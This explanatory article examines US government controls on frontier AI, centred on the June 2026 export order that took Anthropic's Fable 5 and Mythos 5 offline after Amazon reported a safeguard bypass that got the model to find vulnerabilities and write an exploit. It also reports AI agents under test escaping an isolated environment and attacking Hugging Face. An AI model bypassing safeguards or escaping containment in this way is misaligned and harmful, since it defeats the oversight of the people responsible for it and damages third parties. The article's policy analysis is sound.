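# Government intervention in frontier AI: the case that controls are justified and the case that they are overbroad

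## What governments can control in frontier AI, and what "overbroad" means

Government intervention in frontier AI is the use of state power over how companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, when they may release them, and who may use them. For some years governments mostly asked developers for reports, tests and safety plans. The United States went further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described a wider trend, in China as well as the US, of governments wanting a say over release dates, access and capabilities.

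Officials, AI companies, lawyers and researchers disagree about whether government controls on frontier AI address a real danger or go well beyond it. Much of the disagreement depends on what a government is controlling.

### Models, weights and remote access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model can therefore lose this status without changing, because newer models have overtaken it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as also building frontier models.

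A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that European law treats the model as one component of an AI system, the product that people use. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model for any purpose. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

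Customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They have remote access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model running on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore close an account, switch the model off, or run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way to get the model to give help that these safeguards should block. Jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of behaviours.

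The difference between weights and remote access also matters in law. An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to foreign countries or persons. Sending weights abroad is much like sending a file, but answering a foreign customer's question is harder to classify because the weights stay where they were. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce had long held that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and took the opposite position for the first time in June. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

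### Where a state can act

A state can act at five points in the life of a model: the chips, the training, the release, the access and the use.

Chips come first because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, citing TechCrunch, puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The Commerce bureau that runs export controls says the rule is meant to stop firms from circumventing existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Commerce calls this "remote access" to chips, which differs from remote access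 to a model because the customer rents computing power and can use it to train its own model. A licence requirement is less than a ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

Governments usually control training through a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a rule that compares some measured quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity is usually the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order placed requirements, mainly a duty to report, on developers whose training runs exceeded 10²⁶ operations (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). The European Union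 set a lower threshold of 10²⁵. Developers above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

A government can ask or require a developer to submit a finished model for testing before release, which is called pre-release review. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary version in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

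Access concerns who may use a model after its release. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and, at the government's request, first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Access has received less attention than the other points of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company safety frameworks and training thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises, but provide little guidance on who downstream may obtain that capability.

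Finally, governments can control how people use AI. Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such a measure doesn't restrict the model or its lawful users.

A limit on chips applies early enough to prevent a dangerous model from being built, but it also restricts harmless projects that need the same hardware. Prosecution targets the wrongdoer but usually comes after the damage. Rule-makers can reduce this tradeoff somewhat by writing exceptions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes one in the November chip rule for data centres that supply computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users.

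### Targeted and broad measures

A targeted measure applies to one firm, model or capability, while a broad measure applies to a whole class of them. It is hard to write a rule that stays targeted, as the training compute threshold shows. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the threshold as a light burden, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect more and more ordinary models to cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. It also misses some capable models already. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the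 large developers as companies, and they count five to ten of these in the United States.

A single measure can also be targeted in one respect and broad in another, so calling it simply "targeted" or "broad" tells a reader very little. The June order named one company and two families of models, but it covered every foreign national, including, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune*, those living in the United States. By contrast, the November chip rule binds chip sellers and data centres in general, but its main requirement concerns customers from a list of countries.

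In a letter to Commerce, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo acknowledged that the June action concerned a single model but said it raised questions for the whole American AI industry. The reason, according to Mayer Brown, is that if Commerce can treat remote use of a model as an export, any company selling AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment. How far this precedent extends depends on what Commerce does next, so its possible breadth should be distinguished from whom an order actually binds.

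### Five questions about breadth

A measure is overbroad when it covers more people, uses or places, or lasts longer, than the danger requires. Whether a measure is overbroad therefore depends on an estimate of the danger, and someone who expects more harm from a model will find the same measure less excessive. Five questions help identify where people disagree.

A control's breadth depends partly on whom it covers. The June order was an is-informed letter, by which Commerce tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covered deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export. Two weeks later, Commerce kept the control but narrowed the group it covered. Axios'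 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. A narrower control was therefore possible by late June, but it is harder to know whether Commerce could have drawn up such a list on the first day.

Measures also differ in which capabilities they reach. Public accounts traced the alarm in June to the models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the licence requirement applied to the models as a whole, so it treated a foreign customer translating contracts the same as one probing networks. Executive Order 14409 is narrower in this respect because a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models count as "covered". Hoefer distinguishes between controlling models only where they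 pose marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can already do with other available tools, and controlling them wherever a sensitive capability is present. The second approach could cover nearly every frontier model, though Hoefer considers it far easier to administer.

The measures differ most clearly in geographic scope. The June letter applied to all destinations. One of the legal provisions behind it concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown called using that provision to require licences worldwide unprecedented. The November chip rule also imposes a separate licence requirement on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS selected because of the risk of diversion.

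How long a control lasts matters as much as where it applies. The June letter took effect "until further notice", but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon announced that he had withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A control can also outlast its purpose once other models, especially open-weight ones, catch up. The time they need to do so is the capability lag. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as training gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines an alternative, a threshold tied to the largest model so far. For example, a regulator might cover only new models trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train that model, and update the threshold every three months.

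The last question is what evidence the government acts on and who can check it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June controls had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none. The federal framework for reviewing models before release was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce, tests frontier models under agreements with the major developers, but Hoefer found no published standard linking test results to restrictions. Weak evidence doesn't by itself make an order overbroad, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the order is proportionate, meaning that its burden fits the harm it prevents.

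### Four parts of the industry's trajectory

People on both sides claim that intervention will change how the AI industry develops, which some hope for and others fear. This claim covers the industry's pace, direction, location and concentration, and evidence that intervention affects one of these is not evidence that it affects the others.

The most familiar target of control is the pace of development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building limits into chips so that large unauthorised training runs become impossible or very hard. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI enforce limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Both proposals are meant to slow development. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump has objected to anything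 that could hinder an industry he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market.

Direction means what developers choose to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expresses the hope that regulation will discourage secret or insecure training runs, leaving only those that a government knows about and has assessed. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may keep their models just under the legal threshold. If they did, research would shift towards methods the threshold doesn't count, which might not be safer.

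There is at least one concrete example of activity shifting location. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of importers as the US tightened chip exports to China in the early 2020s. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in nearby data centres. The November rule responds to that practice. The example concerns where computing power is located, so it offers little guide to whether laboratories, researchers or customers would move as readily.

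Concentration is the share of the industry held by a few firms. Under Executive Order 14409, the government helps choose which partners get a new model early, and hightechir argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that this makes participation a competitive advantage. The Center for American Progress worries about a hypothetical case in which a president uses this power to hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. Some advocates of regulation would deliberately create a similar advantage by making access to the newest chips conditional on submitting to oversight.

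### Three positions

Defenders of control argue that some capabilities are dangerous enough for a government to act before harm occurs and before the danger is fully proven. Their central argument, which Hoefer describes without endorsing, is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Judging by their actions, the officials behind the June order share this view. Yet the same administration declared in Executive Order 14409 that it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, so its general statements are a poor guide to its position on a given model.

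Critics of broad control object to measures that reach too far or cost too much, but they do not necessarily oppose every restriction. They also doubt that measures called "voluntary" really are. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June executive order, despite its disclaimers, in practice set up a preapproval regime.

Advocates of statutory control want Congress to grant the government power over frontier AI and set the limits of that power. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but asks for mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any such restriction. Anthropic, which had an obvious stake, similarly said in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory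 process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

Members of this last group care most about who decides and by what procedure. Their position isn't midway between the other two, because a statute can be stricter than anything Commerce did in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills as of early December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would write the administration's existing practice into law.

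## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the affair, claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies look for and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic says it had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied to a model.

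The US government had seen Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a single unnamed source close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409, then a week old.

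### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 within days of its launch. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest reconstruction of how it then reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models concerned him, including those from other laboratories. This account comes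 from two people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who described the contact as less accidental, saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global. He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The letter came a day after the call, so any such evaluation was either very quick or already under way.

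Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it he imposed the licence requirement for any foreign person anywhere and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

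Press accounts of the letter differ on its reasons. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters wrote that he noted a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick identified the users he feared without explaining what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would do for them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes the same gap and questions whether export law reached this far. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

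Lutnick's order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By 10 pm, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. He offers no evidence, and the practical reason seems enough to explain the shutdown.

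### Two accounts of the same day

Officials and Anthropic agree that they spoke by phone that Friday but give conflicting accounts of the calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, told the government's side in a post on X. Most other details come from unnamed people on each side, who spoke to Fox Business, Fortune and Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026).

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
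|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened | The full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, through a workaround that Amazon and five other companies found (Fox Business) | A small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models can also find (Anthropic) |
| What officials asked | That Amodei fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Nolan, quoting Sacks) | That the company pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem (Fox Business) |
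| How Anthropic responded | "No, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue" (Axios) | It never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) |
| Whether its chief executive could be reached | The company claimed that Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (Fox Business) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (Fox Business) |
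| How much warning there was | Export controls were a last resort after hours of requests (Nolan, citing Politico) | The government had given no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat (Herrera and Nolan) |

A senior official summed up the government's view as "recklessness" and said that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by taking the concerns seriously. The two sides' accounts may conflict partly because they meant different things by refusing. Politico reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic may still have been willing to repair the model, but officials who wanted it offline that evening could have heard a flat no. This is a guess, but it would explain how both sides could have described the same conversation honestly.

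The timing of the 90-minute deadline is also uncertain. The source close to Anthropic said the demand came in the first call, and Herrera and Nolan also place it before the letter. The Decoder says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply after the letter arrived. If The Decoder is right, the deadline passed at about 6:50 pm, and the models may have stayed up for some hours afterwards. Anthropic's remark that the order took effect immediately fits better with a demand made in the first call.

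The most important disagreement is over what the bypass gave access to, and there is little neutral evidence on it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and concluded that it described a technique defenders use. She called the government's response wildly disproportionate. She is an outside expert, but she reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The letter shows how the profession saw the order, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass unless the signatories had studied the report.

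### Other suggested triggers

Concerns over who was receiving Mythos had damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get access, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan take this from The Washington Post, which reported that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China.

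WIRED identified the firm as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The White House told Anthropic to end the firm's access, and Anthropic did so days before the export controls. SK Telecom denies any link with China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, has major business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. These ties are weak evidence that Mythos was at risk of reaching the Chinese state.

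The withdrawal of access is well supported, because a source close to Anthropic confirmed that the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request. It is less certain that the withdrawal helped cause the June order. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays the Post's report that the administration had at one point considered export controls over the access list. According to the Post alone, the National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. If that is right, the Amazon report gave officials an occasion to impose controls they already had in mind.

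The suggestion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos has much thinner support. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributed it to one person familiar with the matter, who said the suspicion was part of the reason for the controls. In Nolan's summary of the same story, the suspicion was more specifically that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Semafor, which published the story, said it was unclear how the government came to suspect this or what evidence it had. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, and that Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China.

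Some observers instead linked the order to a dispute from earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is contesting in court. Sacks and a White House official both denied that the dispute had anything to do with the June order. The dispute may well have made the calls on 12 June go worse, but no public evidence shows that it motivated the letter.

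### Anthropic's tests and the new classifier

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon and tried to reproduce its results with other models. The same vulnerabilities could be identified by three less capable models: Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic says that every model it tested could also reproduce Fable 5's single exploit demonstration, and it names eight, from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.5. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had only allowed routine defensive work.

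Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. On 12 June it had given a milder description, which mentioned a few minor vulnerabilities but no exploit code. Still, Anthropic named the models, and outsiders with the Amazon report could check most of the claim.

The larger difficulty is that the tests address only part of what seems to have concerned officials. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability. On this view, a bypass is worrying because the next one might unlock more of the model's abilities. Showing that weaker models can match one set of results does not remove that worry, though it is evidence against the claim that Amazon had already unlocked the model's full abilities.

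Anthropic nonetheless trained a new safety classifier against the reported technique, and says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks, or versions of this one adapted to get around the classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Some of this blocking is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably benign, so that a user who slips past them will usually get only harmless help. It calls this zone the safety margin, and had already made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic considers the jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor ones that fall within the margin, and regards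 a universal jailbreak as the real danger. A government that presses for fewer jailbreaks is therefore also pressing for more refusals of harmless requests.

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that they know of no technical fix. If the press accounts were accurate, the government eventually settled for much less than it first demanded.

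Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is striking because Kessler pointed to CAISI as the place where Commerce assesses models when a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. But this is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the company did not say when CAISI reached this view. Testers could also consider the safeguards strong and still believe that the model should not go to foreign users.

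Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A jailbreak would score higher the further it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less skill or effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and the easier it is to find. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

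The first criterion is close to the argument Anthropic had been making since 12 June, and the Amazon technique would score low on it according to Anthropic's own test results. A government might accept all four criteria and still set a lower threshold for action than Anthropic would.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington within two days of the shutdown and met officials at Commerce on 15 June, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross present. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. But by 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal, which would include a joint framework for judging when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

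In his second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress" and exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Commerce kept the controls on Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, for users Commerce had approved, while the more heavily safeguarded version meant for general use remained restricted.

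On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Reuters saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

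Anthropic published its own, more detailed version as four commitments:

1. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
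3. It will set up dedicated teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard of security and evaluation for the developers of frontier models.

Several of these extend work that Anthropic was already doing, since it had collaborated with government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years. But Commerce had now shown that it could switch off the company's main product, and had said that it might do so again. The government also kept some influence over access after the licence requirement ended. On the day Commerce withdrew the requirement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

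### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. In a memo that The Information reported and The Decoder relays, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview.

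According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the preview began with around 20 companies on 26 June, the date of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's public wording in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) was softer than its chief executive's, and said only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, by the company's account, OpenAI sends names and the government gives feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and objected to making it a "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

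The model had not reached the most dangerous level by OpenAI's own measure. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

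The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. The model went on general release on 9 July, after OpenAI said the government had cleared it. Altman said his company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but he did not say what they were, so nobody outside the talks can judge whether the delay made the model safer. Altman was content for the government to test new models if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next round to go more smoothly.

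The staged release probably harmed OpenAI less than the order harmed Anthropic, which had to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI was also responding to a request rather than an order, but it made its choice while the order against Anthropic was still in force. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order.

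## The case for government control of frontier models

The administration said little in public about why it issued the June order. Researchers, lawyers, campaigners and some executives whose companies the rules would bind have made a fuller case for control. They offer four independent arguments.

### Developers do not bear the full cost

A company that builds a frontier model keeps the revenue if the model succeeds, but most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and pollution is the usual example. If a frontier model could do far more damage than its developer could pay for, and if companies give less weight to other people's losses than to their own, then a developer will take more risk than is good for society, even when its staff are careful and well-meaning.

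Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $20 billion from releasing a model, and the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, five times what the company would earn. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it still expects to profit from the release.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies themselves admit there is a good chance that superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, would end human life. He compared building it to Russian roulette, which understates the danger because a roulette player risks only his own life.

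A much smaller example came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, notes that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admits that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the argument for controls holds if there is even a modest chance that he is right.

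Prevention is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI pays for all of it, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Developers have their own reasons to be careful, including their reputations, and courts can make them pay for moderate harms. The argument for government control is therefore strongest for harms that exceed a company's assets, because no court could collect the full damages. This is a reason to prefer rules that apply before a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for frontier models to undergo technical testing, as aircraft do, and for the government to have the power to block or reverse a release.

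### Some harms cannot be undone

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out an export lawyer's case for the June order and calls that case persuasive. The argument is that export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and that they exist to govern things like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses. If officials had concluded that a jailbreak could give foreign persons dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious step was to stop the deemed export at once and settle the technical merits afterwards.

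The reasoning assumes that the harm would be permanent, that the stoppage would be temporary, and that the suspicion is credible. Officials who halt a safe model can switch it back on after some disruption to its users, but they may never be able to correct the mistake of leaving a dangerous one running. Stopping a model can therefore be right even if the danger is unlikely. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar loss is worth avoiding at a cost of up to a billion dollars. The same arithmetic could justify stopping almost anything if officials imagine a large enough disaster, so much depends on how much evidence they should need before acting.

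The argument is strongest for controls imposed before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and switched the models off within hours, so their release was largely reversible. The company couldn't undo what users had already done with them, such as finding a flaw in a power grid's software. But the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and had a chance to stop the release then, when a delay would not have interrupted any customer's work.

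Officials who impose controls before establishing the facts also take on a duty to establish them soon. In June they lifted the controls in less than three weeks, although Lutnick's letter had given Anthropic little to answer. Loveless observes that export law has dealt with questions of evidence and procedure for decades with chips and encryption, but has barely begun to do so with models that change weekly.

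Amodei cites a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he thought early rules might well miss the real risks, and Anthropic settled for supporting disclosure laws. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules.

### Competition defeats voluntary restraint

Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that both slow down. If one slows down alone, the other takes its customers and builds the next frontier model first. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and they end up with an outcome that neither wanted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied it to the AI companies in July 2026.

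Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, written in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to rising capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe, presumably because the less careful developers would then lead. One executive, quoted in TIME and then by Semafor, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

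This is Anthropic's account of its own retreat, and a company that wants to keep building has a strong incentive to conclude that stopping alone would be dangerous. In addition to citing competition, Anthropic (2026) said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. A government that wrote the same thresholds into law would relieve the competitive pressure but still face this measurement problem.

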